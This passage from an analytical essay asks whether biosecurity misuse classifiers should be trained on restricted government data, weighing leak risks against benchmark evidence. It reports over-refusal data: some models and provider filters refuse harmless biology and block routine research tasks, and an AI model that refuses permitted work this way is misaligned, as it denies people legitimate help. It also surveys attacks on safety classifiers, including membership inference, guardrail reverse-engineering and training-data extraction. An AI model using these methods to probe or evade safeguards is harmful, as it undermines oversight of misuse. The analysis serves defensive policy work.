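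The test was hard because developers had trained most of these guards for general safety, and the guards had to read raw genetic sequences without any software to analyse them. The post is also a company's own account and was not peer reviewed. Still, the results weaken the case for secret information as the first remedy. The experts who wrote the tasks classified the hazards with published risk categories, so a guard that misses them has plenty of public biology left to learn. LatchBio also gave gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral a written biosecurity policy to apply, and both did badly anyway. A rule, even one from a government, is of little use to a classifier that can't tell whether a piece of biology falls under it. LatchBio later ran its benchmark on Grok 4.6, a full chatbot model from xAI, and got its best result up to then. It credited this mainly to the model's intelligence and less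 to input classifiers.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an open guard built by a method modelled on Anthropic's. Its constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and the alarming vocabulary but change the intent, so that the classifier cannot succeed by reacting to words alone. LatchBio found much the same fault in the other guards. On seven public safety benchmarks, the smaller version missed an average of 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers report that it had a better combined score than open guards more than 30 times its size.

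None of the seven benchmarks is specific to biology, so nobody knows yet whether the twins would help there. Writing a harmless twin could require secret knowledge, because the author has to know which change makes a request harmless. Published biology is probably enough to determine this for most topics, but for a few, only a government might know.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained the same classifier with and without restricted material, so none measures *g*. The nuclear classifier learned from NNSA's indicators and did well in Anthropic's published test, but Anthropic gave no results for a version trained without them.

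An experiment to test whether secret information improves a classifier would need three versions, all trained from the same starting model. The public version would be trained on openly available rules, perhaps based on a graded list of biological risks like the one in *BioTIER* (2026). The government version would add official risk indicators to those rules. The expert version would instead add an equal number of new rules that biosecurity specialists wrote from published sources. Without the expert version, the experimenters could not tell whether an improvement came from the secret information or from extra rules and specialist attention. All three versions should have the same number of training examples, because more data can help by itself. The developer should also train each version several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

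Officials would then run every version on a hidden test set, with thresholds set to give each the same false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. Different people should write the test and the indicators, or the government version would have an unfair advantage. Officials should report results separately for well-known threats, public threats that are easy to overlook, and threats that only the government knows. They would also need examples of legitimate research that resembles each group, to see whether the official indicators reduce false alarms.

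The test set does not need to be very large. Suppose the expert version catches 85% of the dangerous questions and the government version catches 90%. If officials test each version on different questions, they need nearly 700 per version for an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They need far fewer if they test both versions on the same questions. For example, if 7% of the questions are caught only by the government version and 2% only by the expert version, about 280 questions are enough. It is harder to write enough questions about secret threats, because if officials know of only a dozen such threats, 280 questions about them amount to much less than 280 independent tests.

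If the government version did better only on secret threats, the gain's value would depend on how often people ask about those threats. If it did no better than the expert version on any group, and allowed no more legitimate research, the developer could hire specialists instead of using secret information.

A developer could rehearse the experiment now without any secrets. It would remove one class of threat from its constitution, train a classifier on the rest, and test it on the missing class. The detection rate would show how well a classifier trained on public rules detects threats those rules don't cover, and adding back a few examples would show how much each one improves detection. The rehearsal would probably overstate how well the classifier would detect real secret threats, because the underlying model's general training will have included material about the missing class but not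 about a real secret.

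## Privacy research: how training data leaks from a classifier

The expected harm in the break-even rule depends on *q*, the yearly probability of a leak, and *L*, the harm that a leak does. Restricted material can leak from a classifier in four ways. People who query the trained model may infer what was in its training data, or build a copy of it. The requests it blocks may show which topics the developer considers dangerous, even if every training record stays hidden. Anyone who obtains the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can examine them outside the developer's control. Staff or suppliers may also lose, steal or pass on the files used to build the classifier.

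Researchers have measured the first kind of leak far more than the others. Most of them study personal privacy, and test whether someone can tell that a dataset included a particular person's record. But a government that shares threat information usually wants to protect a fact, and one fact can appear in many records, so a method that hides each individual record can still reveal the fact.

### Recognising a training record

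Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It works because a model tends to be more confident about its training examples than about similar examples from elsewhere. The technique can only confirm a guess, because the attacker must supply the text to test.

Attacks that try to identify a model's training data can be weak against ordinary text classifiers. In *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, Novak and Abusaqer (2026) tested two models that label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Their attack tried to distinguish training sentences from sentences in a different collection. It had an AUC of 0.56 against a simple word-based model and 0.58 against a small language model, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even these figures may be too high, because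 both models made larger errors on the outside sentences than on unused sentences from the training collection. The attack may partly have detected a difference between the two collections.

Safety classifiers look more exposed. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open language models to detect toxic content, jailbreaks and users in distress. They call their work the first systematic study of membership inference on such classifiers. They aimed their attack at ambiguous cases, reasoning that a classifier has to memorise these because the general pattern doesn't settle them. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attack identified 19% of the training conversations labelled as showing distress. The best existing methods on their own found less than a third as many, hardly better than chance.

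Hughes and colleagues found stronger signals of leakage for hate speech and controversial topics than for financial crime or drug abuse, and they suggest that categories requiring subjective judgement leak more. Dual-use biology has many ambiguous cases, and developers would want secret information most for those cases. If the same pattern holds in biology, the records that improve a classifier most are also the easiest to identify.

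The 19% figure somewhat overstates the practical risk. The attacker had the classifier's exact probabilities and a second classifier trained on similar data, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only whether the system blocked something. The figure also applies only to the ambiguous examples that the attack picked out, not to the whole training set. Low base rates also produce many false positives for attackers, as they do for reviewers. If ten of 1,000 candidate texts were in the training data, an attack with these rates would pick about two of the ten and about 50 of the others.

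Logs of attempted misuse are a special case because the people who attempted it already have the text. A group that had asked a chatbot for help with a weapon could, in principle, run its own transcript through the classifier to find out whether the developer had noticed.

### Recovering the text itself

Reconstruction, in which an attacker recovers the content of training records, is a more serious leak. A model that writes text can produce details the attacker never had, whereas a classifier that returns one score only reacts to details the attacker supplies and gives very little information with each query.

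The closest published match to restricted threat material comes from cybersecurity. In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, Llama-2-7B, on two collections of material about cyberattacks, then tried to extract sensitive details such as email addresses and software versions. Their attacker knew the surrounding text with the sensitive details removed. The model reproduced 12% to 22% of these details exactly, depending on the collection and the type of detail. The rate for network port numbers, up to 19%, probably overstates memorisation, because a model can output a common number like port 80 without learning it from this material. Email addresses are much harder to guess, and about 13% of them leaked.

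Exact matching can also miss leaks. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models often produced near-copies of the examples their developers had used to fine-tune them. Comparing text by meaning detected at least ten times as many of these as comparing it character by character. Comparison by meaning is the better measure for a secret method, since a paraphrase does as much harm as a copy. The attack does not immediately carry over to closed models.

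Attack success rates for models that write text vary so much that a developer can't apply a rate measured on one dataset to another. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that attacks identified from under 1% to 41% of the training records at a 1% false-positive rate, depending on the data, the model and the attack.

Many guard models are themselves language models with a restricted output. ShieldGemma, for example, computes its score from the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No", as *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) explains. The restriction helps only while the operator controls access to the model, because someone with the weights has a complete language model and can study it as one.

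### Why small and repetitive datasets leak more

A record is easier to identify if it had a large influence on the model, and in a small dataset each record has more influence. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, worked this out for a simplified classifier that represents each class by the average of its training examples. If a class has *S* examples, one record shifts the average by an amount proportional to 1/*S*. The average also varies at random, depending on which other examples are in the class, by an amount proportional to 1/√*S*. The record's effect relative to this variation is therefore proportional to 1/√*S*. For large classes the attacker's advantage shrinks at the same rate:

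TPR − FPR ≈ *c* / √*S*.

TPR is the share of training records that the attack correctly identifies, FPR is the share of outside records that it wrongly identifies as training records, and *c* depends on the record and the chosen FPR.

Real image classifiers roughly followed this rule on average, so a hundred times as many examples would cut the advantage about tenfold. For the most exposed record, the same increase would cut it only about 3.5-fold. A restricted example that resembles nothing else in the dataset could easily be one of these exposed records. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), an early paper on the subject, reports that models with fewer classes leak less, which favors a classifier that only separates harmful from benign.

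A developer with only a few restricted examples may want to repeat them so that thousands of public ones don't outweigh them. But Hughes and colleagues found that including each document twice raised the attack's AUC on ambiguous examples by 0.11 on average. Four copies raised it by 0.14, and the attack reached 0.955, close to the maximum of 1. Paraphrases lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.10 and improved the classifier's accuracy.

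Mixing in other data was less reliable. Combining several kinds of conversation in the training data modestly reduced leakage when Hughes and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, but not when they retrained the whole model. A developer therefore can't assume that a large public dataset will hide a few restricted records.

Paraphrasing hides a document's wording but not its content, and this limit matters more for threat information than for personal data. If a classifier is trained on twenty paraphrases that describe one secret method, an attacker may be unable to tell which document the developer started from, but the classifier will have learned the method more thoroughly.

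### What copies and blocks give away

An attacker can also send a classifier many queries and train a copy on its answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the first formal account of this to 2016 and notes that by 2020 researchers had copied text classifiers built on language models. The quality of the copy depends partly on what the service returns. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), scores carry more information per query than bare labels, though labels can be enough if the attacker sends more queries. Using 5,000 queries that returned probabilities, the method in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) produced a copy of an image classifier with 88.8% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the original. Explanations also help the attacker, and in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025), which deals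 with models of networks and molecules, they helped most when queries were scarce. A refusal that explains its reasons in detail may also make the classifier easier to copy.

Attackers can also copy commercial safeguards. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes imitating the guardrails of three chatbots for less than $85 in fees, with a rule-matching rate above 0.92. The data covered jailbreaks and similar attacks, not biology. An attacker can practise on a copy without the developer noticing. But the copy reflects only the topics that the queries touched, so it may match the original well overall and still behave differently on one rare secret topic.

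A classifier's decisions to block text can leak information even if no one builds a copy of the classifier. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what the categories of an undocumented text classifier mean when it returns only labels. They searched for sentences that represent each category, and on average about 92% of these received the expected label. They designed the method for auditing, and it recovers a broad concept such as spam, not a list of forbidden details. On a larger scale, *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) infers patterns of moderation in five countries from a decade of decisions about posts.

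The formula for precision also shows how much an attacker can learn from one block. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular step matters to a weapon, and a classifier blocks 90% of questions about steps that matter and 30% of questions about steps that don't (these numbers are invented). A block then raises the attacker's estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If secret information lets the developer reduce the 30% to 1%, a block raises the estimate to 99%, so narrower blocking gives the attacker stronger evidence that the step matters.

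The way a system blocks an answer also affects how much it reveals. A classifier that stops an answer partway through, as Anthropic's does, gives the user a hint about which part set it off. Withholding the whole answer until the check is complete removes the hint but makes users wait. A classifier that silently sends the conversation to a reviewer reveals nothing at the time, but it lets the answer through.

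### Stolen or released weights

If someone has the weights, limits on queries and outputs no longer apply. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to sort news articles into four topics. They compared its weights before and after fine-tuning and chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages that would move the original weights in the same direction. A model trained on those passages sorted the news with 80% accuracy, compared with about 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real training data. The method gained less on film reviews, reaching 64%, compared with 55% for random passages and 81% for the real data.

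Morris and colleagues did not recover the training records, and they needed both sets of weights. But for threat information, the substitute texts could themselves be a leak, because a list of public documents that affect a classifier in the same way as the secret ones might show a reader where to look. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives the example of a pet photograph classifier. An attacker who recovers pictures of cats and dogs has learned what kind of data the developer used, even if none of the pictures is real. Weights can also reveal how many examples a developer used for fine-tuning, according to *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024). Recovering exact records with a mathematical guarantee is harder, and *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery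 Guarantees* (2026) relies on idealised assumptions about the data to do it.

### People and files

An employee who copies the training file needs none of these techniques. The file contains all the information in its original words, and a backup, a contractor's laptop or a log of failed test questions may too. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that even when a leak is documented, its source can be hard to identify because many devices and suppliers handle the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends tracking tools and secure computing environments for the most sensitive pathogen data. These measures would protect the files but not a finished classifier that leaves the secure environment.

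For a closed classifier with a simple output, the most likely route to a serious leak is probably a person leaking files, because every other route gives the attacker less and requires more skill. Privacy experiments don't estimate how often people do this.

### The gap in the evidence on biology

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much training data leaks from a biological misuse classifier. Chan and colleagues warn that extraction and membership attacks could expose proprietary biological designs or sensitive genomic data.

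Some biological classifiers have features that raise the risk of leaking training data. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes one, BioSafe-Guard, whose developers trained it on 300 prompts about designing toxins and 300 about harmless proteins, in four passes over the full set. That is a small dataset by the standards of Tobaben and colleagues. The prompts came from a public protein database, so a leak would reveal no secrets, but a developer with restricted examples might well have about as few.

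Hughes and colleagues also tried their attack outside safety, on a classifier that screens social media posts for depression. The attack reached an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.61 to 0.65 for the standard version. The weakness therefore seems to affect fine-tuned two-class text classifiers in general, and a biological one would probably share it, though how badly is unknown. These rates can't be put directly into the break-even rule, because they describe how often an attack succeeds when a skilled attacker already has the right access, while *q* also depends on whether anyone gets that access and tries.

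### Comparing the routes in bits

Information theory provides a common unit, the bit, for measuring how much the developer learns through each route. If an answer reduces the number of equally likely possibilities from *N* to *n*, it conveys log₂(*N*/*n*) bits. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses this measure for how much an audit leaks about a model's identity, where narrowing 1,000 candidate models to 20 leaks about 5.6 bits.

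A computer stores a character of plain text in eight bits, but English is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit of new information, on the usual rough estimate. With six characters to a word, including the space, a 2,000-word list of risk indicators carries roughly 12,000 bits. The other sizes in this table are also invented:

| Route | Example | Information conveyed |
|---|---|---|
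| Raw examples | 1,000 conversations of 200 words each | about 1,200,000 bits |
| Risk indicators | A list of 2,000 words | about 12,000 bits |
| Expert labels | 300 yes-or-no labels | at most 300 bits |
| Red-team feedback | A 50-word description of a fault | about 300 bits |
| Hidden test set | One score out of 100 | less than 7 bits |

The indicator list contains at least 40 times as much information as the labels, and the raw examples contain 100 times as much as the list. These differences would remain even if the one-bit estimate were far off. The amount of secret information a developer receives also limits what can leak later, so a developer who received 300 bits can't leak more than that.

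But the danger of a leak depends on what the bits reveal and what the recipient already knows, so counting bits does not measure it. The red-team report carries about as many bits as the labels, yet nearly all of them may be about the filter and none about the secret. A single bit can also be valuable. If a rival of the soft-drink company has narrowed the recipe to two processes that each take a year to test, one yes-or-no answer has a one-in-two chance of saving the rival a wasted year. That answer would be useless to someone who has never made a drink, as would a 12,000-bit list to someone who already knows everything on it.

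The harm depends on what the recipient lacks, and an advanced weapons programme may lack only confirmation, so a low bit count can't show that a route is safe. Someone who knows the subject has to judge that by reading the 300 questions before anyone labels them. The bit count is still useful for ruling routes out, since a holder with two routes that work equally well should choose the one with the lower count.

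### Differential privacy and repeated facts

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change what a model reveals. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record, let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *R* be any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *R*,

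Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *R*] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually achieve the guarantee by limiting each record's influence during training and adding random noise.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including a record in the training data can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. A membership inference attack with a 5% false-positive rate could therefore identify at most about 13.6% of the training records, so the 19% that Hughes and colleagues achieved would be impossible.

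The guarantee weakens quickly when a fact appears in several records. For *k* records the factor is e^(*k*ε). If ten reports describe the same method, then even with ε = 1 the bound lets a result become e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely, which is no protection. The actual leak may be much smaller, but the bound no longer rules out a large one. A developer could restore the original factor for the group by setting ε to 0.1, but this would require much more noise.

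A deeper problem is that the developer wants the classifier to learn the secret. Suppose a classifier trained without a secret method would have a 10% chance of blocking a question about it. If the method appears in one record and ε is 1, training on that record can raise the chance to at most about 27%. The secret is fairly safe, but most such questions still get through. If the method appears in ten records, the classifier can learn to block these questions every time, but the guarantee no longer limits what the blocks reveal. Differential privacy is therefore a poor fit for a government that needs to keep a general pattern secret, though it suits a hospital that wants to learn one without revealing any patient's details.

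Private training can still protect the incidental contents of a record, such as a user's name in a misuse log or a single phrase that would identify a source. Tobaben and colleagues estimated that an image classifier trained without it would need about 19,000 examples per class for the average record to be as hard to identify as private training guarantees at ε = 1, measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the most exposed record, the estimate was about seven million per class, even at a false-positive rate of 10%. They add that with tens of thousands of examples per class and a good starting model, private training often has a negligible effect on accuracy. The effect depends on how much data there is, and restricted examples are likely to be scarce, so a classifier that depended on them would probably lose more accuracy.

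### What each defence stops and costs

The most effective step is for the holder to supply rules, from which the developer writes synthetic examples before training. Nobody can then reconstruct the original records from the model, because it was never trained on them. The files are also less damaging if someone steals them. The classifier loses any detection that only raw examples could provide, and no one has measured that loss. The rules themselves may still be sensitive, and synthetic examples written from a secret rule can reveal it.

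Removing duplicates takes little effort and, judging by the repetition tests, is worthwhile. But Batan Arachchige and colleagues call it impractical for common details such as port numbers, which appear in many records for good reason. Training for less time can also help. When Novak and Abusaqer trained on their data for two passes instead of three, the attack's AUC fell slightly, from 0.580 to 0.565, and the model's accuracy barely changed.

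The simplest protection at the output is to show users only whether the system blocked their request. A service that has to return scores can add noise to them. Small amounts of noise lowered the AUC of Hughes and colleagues' attack by two to five percentage points and the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. A larger amount lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.70 for the smallest model. Neither measure hides whether a request was blocked. Cryptography has the same limit, because it can conceal a hazard list from the person checking against it but not the result of the check.

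Limiting queries reduces what one user can learn, since a thousand block-or-allow answers carry at most 1,000 bits. But an attacker can open many accounts, and a strict limit hinders laboratories that use a model heavily. A limit also may not reduce the quality of a copied model in proportion, because more queries don't always produce a better copy. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), some copies of language models got worse as the number of queries rose to 10,000. Limits do little against someone who needs only one answer to one well-chosen question.

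Good security for the classifier's weights keeps a thief from bypassing the controls on its outputs. It costs money and slows engineers down, but a frontier model developer has to protect its main model anyway, and the classifier can share the same defences. The developer can go further and never release the classifier. Smaller companies then can't use it, operators of open-weight models can't add it to theirs, and independent researchers can't examine it as LatchBio examined open guards. Someone with access to both the classifier and the secret material has to check it for them.

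The defences that give a classifier using restricted material the most protection for the least loss are using rules instead of raw examples, returning only a block-or-allow decision, and keeping the weights closed. Private training also helps when the records contain personal details. None of these defences stops a correct block from confirming that a topic matters.

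## Benchmark tests: bias, over-blocking and blind spots

Restricted material can make a classifier worse even if none of it leaks. An intelligence file records the threats that officials looked for and found, so a classifier trained on it tends to miss the threats they overlooked. People outside the government can't read the file, which makes the bias hard to find.

### How restricted material skews a detector

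As an invented example, suppose that half of all real threats involve biological agents on an official list. Intelligence agencies watch the listed agents closely and learn of 90% of the threats that involve them, but only 10% of the others. Nine tenths of the threats in their file will then involve listed agents. A classifier trained on the file might catch 95% of requests about listed agents and 40% of the rest.

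If officials test this classifier on hidden questions drawn from the same file, it scores 89.5% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%), but it catches only 67.5% of the real mix of threats. A hidden test can therefore reveal the developer's mistaken assumptions, but not those of the people who compiled the file.

Official lists also shape work outside government. *BioTIER*, SecureBio's graded benchmark of biological risk, has 398 prompts that models should refuse. Of these, 174 concern agents on the US select agent list or the list of the Australia Group, a body of countries that coordinate export controls. Smallpox and anthrax, both familiar from past state weapons programmes, have the most prompts. SecureBio tagged the prompts about listed agents so that developers could apply special rules to those agents, and it wrote others that name no agent so that a model can't succeed by recognising names.

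A classifier that has mostly seen famous agents may learn to react to their names. The open guards that LatchBio tested did something like this when they flagged routine research on well-known diseases. On BioTIER, every model that SecureBio tested reliably refused the same ten prompts, seven of which concerned listed agents. This is a weaker hint, because chance would produce a share that high about 9% of the time.

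Expert disagreement is another source of bias, because the people who label borderline biology have to judge how dangerous it is. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that specialists disagree even about how serious the overall risk is. If each expert labels a borderline case correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 97% of the time. But only one or two people may have both the clearance and the biological expertise to label secret material. They may also have trained in the same programme and learned the same mistakes, which a majority vote would not correct.

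SecureBio included a prompt only if its reviewers reached a consensus. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably removes the cases that experts found hardest. The benchmark's borderline prompts are therefore likely to be easier to classify than those in real traffic.

### Errors that few people can see

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that developers often describe their biological evaluations too vaguely for outsiders to judge their quality. Epoch AI doubts that the need to protect dangerous information fully explains this vagueness. A classifier trained on government secrets would be even harder to judge, because the public would not see the training data and probably would not see the test either.

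Publication lets outsiders catch mistakes. For example, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists GPT-5.5 Pro among the models tested twice, whereas the paper lists GPT-5.5. Far fewer people can see a wrong entry in a secret list of risk indicators. Suppose each person with access has a 10% chance of noticing it in a given year. With 50 readers, someone will almost certainly notice within the year. With two, the chance is 19% a year, and the error goes unnoticed for more than five years on average.

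Deliberate exceptions could last just as long. An official might ask the developer to stop flagging a topic because the government's own scientists work on it, or a corrupt insider might remove a topic to help someone else. To an outsider, either would look like an ordinary miss. Nobody has measured how often such exceptions happen or how long they last. A developer could guard against them with little effort by requiring two people to approve each exception and recording their names.

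### What BioTIER measured

BioTIER, which SecureBio published in July 2026, measures both whether a detector lets dangerous requests through and whether it refuses harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand and sorted them into three sets.

| Set | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance: a narrow range of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Refuse almost everyone |
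| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Related biology: ordinary science, and harmless questions close to the boundary | 144 | Answer everyone |

Between April and June 2026, SecureBio sent each prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. Each conversation was a single question, and the models had no tools. If the provider's filter stopped the request, SecureBio counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three language models voted on whether the answer contained the specific content the user had asked for. A substantive answer with warnings still counted as an answer, and a vague one counted as a refusal.

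Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest model, refusing 96.4% of the dangerous prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6%, and the best open-weight model, GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%. The developer's name was a poor predictor of a model's refusal rate, since Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused just 41.1%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, the lowest share of any model, while most models answered over 98%. SecureBio attributes most of these mistaken refusals to questions near the boundary rather than ordinary biology. Its counts only partly support this, because the model usually refused 23 of the 60 boundary prompts, but it also refused 10 of the other 84, on subjects such as protein engineering and structural biology.

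SecureBio tested four of the models again on 2 July, five to seven weeks after their first runs, with the same prompts and grading:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | In July | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |

None of the four changed by more than about two points on the harmless prompts. Gemini's gain therefore affected ordinary users very little, which is evidence that a developer can block more hazards without blocking much more science. None of Gemini's refusals in May came from a filter at the provider's interface, but almost all of its refusals in July did, so Google had presumably added one.

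The changes also show how quickly a test result can go out of date. An auditor who had certified GPT-5.5 in May would have certified a noticeably stricter system than the one people were using in July. SecureBio has promised to update its public refusal tracker regularly, and it also reports safeguard results on a wider dashboard of biological benchmarks. The published runs end on 2 July, so they don't cover models released since then.

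BioTIER measures the kinds of error that restricted material might cause or correct, but it cannot show where those errors come from. It tests whole systems, in which both the model's training and the provider's filters produce refusals, and it does not compare classifiers trained with and without secret information. SecureBio did not test jailbreaks, long conversations or other languages. It also did not grade answers for accuracy, so an inaccurate answer to a dangerous question counts the same as an accurate one.

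### Why benchmarks disagree about over-blocking

SecureBio concludes that most generally available models seldom refuse legitimate science. Results were much worse on BioSecBench-Refusal, the benchmark of research tasks that LatchBio's staff helped to write. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and agent software, which refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a concealed hazard. Most often, the provider's filter blocked the task before the agent began reasoning.

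The two benchmarks produced very different results even for the same model. GPT-5.5 answered at least about 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts, but LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of its routine research tasks.

The most likely reason is that the benchmarks contain different kinds of harmless work. BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally short and conceptual. A research agent handles sequences, data files and practical steps, all of which look more like hazardous work. A classifier can therefore do well on textbook questions and still block harmless laboratory work.

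A refusal rate can also be hard to interpret. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. Within each group the task stays the same, while the risk rises from benign to borderline to dual-use. In a shorter account of the work, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic report that 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of these prompts, under a strict definition of refusal. A very low rate could mean that a model has good judgement or that it has no safeguards, so the researchers added 15 prompts that every model should refuse.

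Groups of matched prompts would be a good way to test whether a classifier trained on restricted material has learned something about risk or just the list of agents. Its score should rise with the danger of the task, not only when a listed agent appears.

### The theme that SecureBio would not name

BioTIER divides its dangerous prompts into 29 themes. One theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that each of the four strictest models wrongly answered. Even the strictest model answered half of the prompts in that theme, and 36 of the 52 models answered all of them. SecureBio withheld the theme's name because it would tell an attacker what to ask.

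This is BioTIER's best evidence for using restricted knowledge. Specialists who understood the hazards organised them systematically, wrote questions about each, and found a gap that apparently affects the whole industry. A developer that knew only its overall score would have had no reason to look for it. But the result supports using expert knowledge more than it supports using government secrets, because SecureBio drew up its themes with research organisations and university experts.

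Because the prompts are secret, outsiders also can't tell why nearly every model answered them. The models may have failed to detect a serious danger, or the specialists may have classified ordinary science as dangerous, in which case the models were right to answer. A biologist who could read the prompts would probably form a view in minutes, but the public has to rely on SecureBio's judgment.

Developers and vetted researchers can apply to see the prompts, so the claim can be checked. A second panel of specialists who did not help write BioTIER could rate the prompts, unlabelled and mixed with harmless ones. SecureBio could then publish how often the panel agreed with its labels, without naming the theme. High agreement would make the reported blind spot much more credible.

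### One shared list or many

If the gap is real, it arose without any official list that all developers had to use. Such a list could create more such gaps. *BioTIER* aims for a common baseline, but it also warns that uniform safeguards risk shared blind spots. An attacker who found one would get past every developer's safeguards, and no developer would catch the request and alert the others.

The opposing argument is that uneven safeguards let a user try different models until a lax one answers. Suppose five services each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one answers a given dangerous request is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If they all use the same list and miss the same requests, the chance stays at 10%.

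Whether variety among filters helps therefore depends on whether an attacker must get past all of them or only one. When a request has to pass several filters in a row, independent mistakes protect the public, because a later filter may catch what an earlier one missed. The same independence helps an attacker who can choose among services, since only one filter has to miss the request. People who misuse public chatbots can usually choose among them, which favours a common list.

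In practice, model shopping helps an attacker less than the example suggests, because real models' mistakes are strongly correlated. Strict models generally refuse whatever lax models refuse, and more, although xAI's Grok models are a partial exception. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and six models combined answered only 388, so an attacker who has found one very lax model gains little from trying others.

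Trying prompts on several models matters more among closed models. The four that SecureBio retested in July together answered around 60% of the dangerous prompts, though Claude Opus 4.8 contributed none of the answers. Using the other three together, rather than alone, raised the number of prompts answered by 9.3%.

A shared list cannot constrain developers who ignore it or users who remove a model's safeguards. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that the open-weight models her team tested were comparable in capability to frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. SecureBio estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones in capability. A shared list would mainly protect services that run on a company's own computers, and attackers would still have alternatives.

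A common minimum that each developer supplements with its own categories and tests seems better than either extreme. It would bring the laxest participating services up to a shared standard, and one developer could still catch what the others miss. *BioTIER* makes a similar case and asks for varied adversarial testing and regular revision of the categories. The common minimum should be public as far as possible. If five developers hold the same secret list and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one does is almost 5%.

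### Auditing without disclosure

An auditor has to find out whether a classifier works without publishing what it looks for. SecureBio's published rules for its own model assessments show one way to do this. SecureBio keeps some tasks to itself and checks whether models do better on the tasks it has shared, which would suggest that those had leaked. It also plants canary strings, unique markers that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere. Developers may not train on its evaluations. They receive only summary scores, so they can't tune a model to particular questions.

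SecureBio lets developers flag confidential business information for removal from a report, but not unfavourable results. When it withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. It also publishes corrections. Both practices would matter a great deal for a classifier trained on secrets, because readers could at least learn whether the missing material changes the conclusions.

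A summary score can hide a serious failure in one category, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.4% overall but answered half of the questions in one dangerous theme. Reporting results by risk category would reveal such failures, but it requires many more questions. If an auditor divides 100 questions among ten categories and the classifier catches eight out of ten in one of them, its true detection rate there could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. With 100 questions in each category, a score of 80% would be accurate to within about eight percentage points.

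Separate scores also reveal somewhat more than a single overall score. Ten scores, each out of ten, carry at most about 35 bits, compared with less than seven for one score out of 100. The category names are probably the larger risk. An auditor can publish scores under code numbers, as SecureBio did for its themes, and give the names only to people allowed to see them.

Hidden tests can't reveal a bias in the list from which officials drew them. Reviewers have to read the list itself to find one, and they should be people who have the necessary clearance but did not help compile it. They could relabel a random sample of entries. If they checked 300 and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries were wrong. They could also ask independent specialists to write down the threats they would expect the list to include, then compare the answers with the list.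 The public report would need to contain only the number of errors, omissions and unexplained exceptions.

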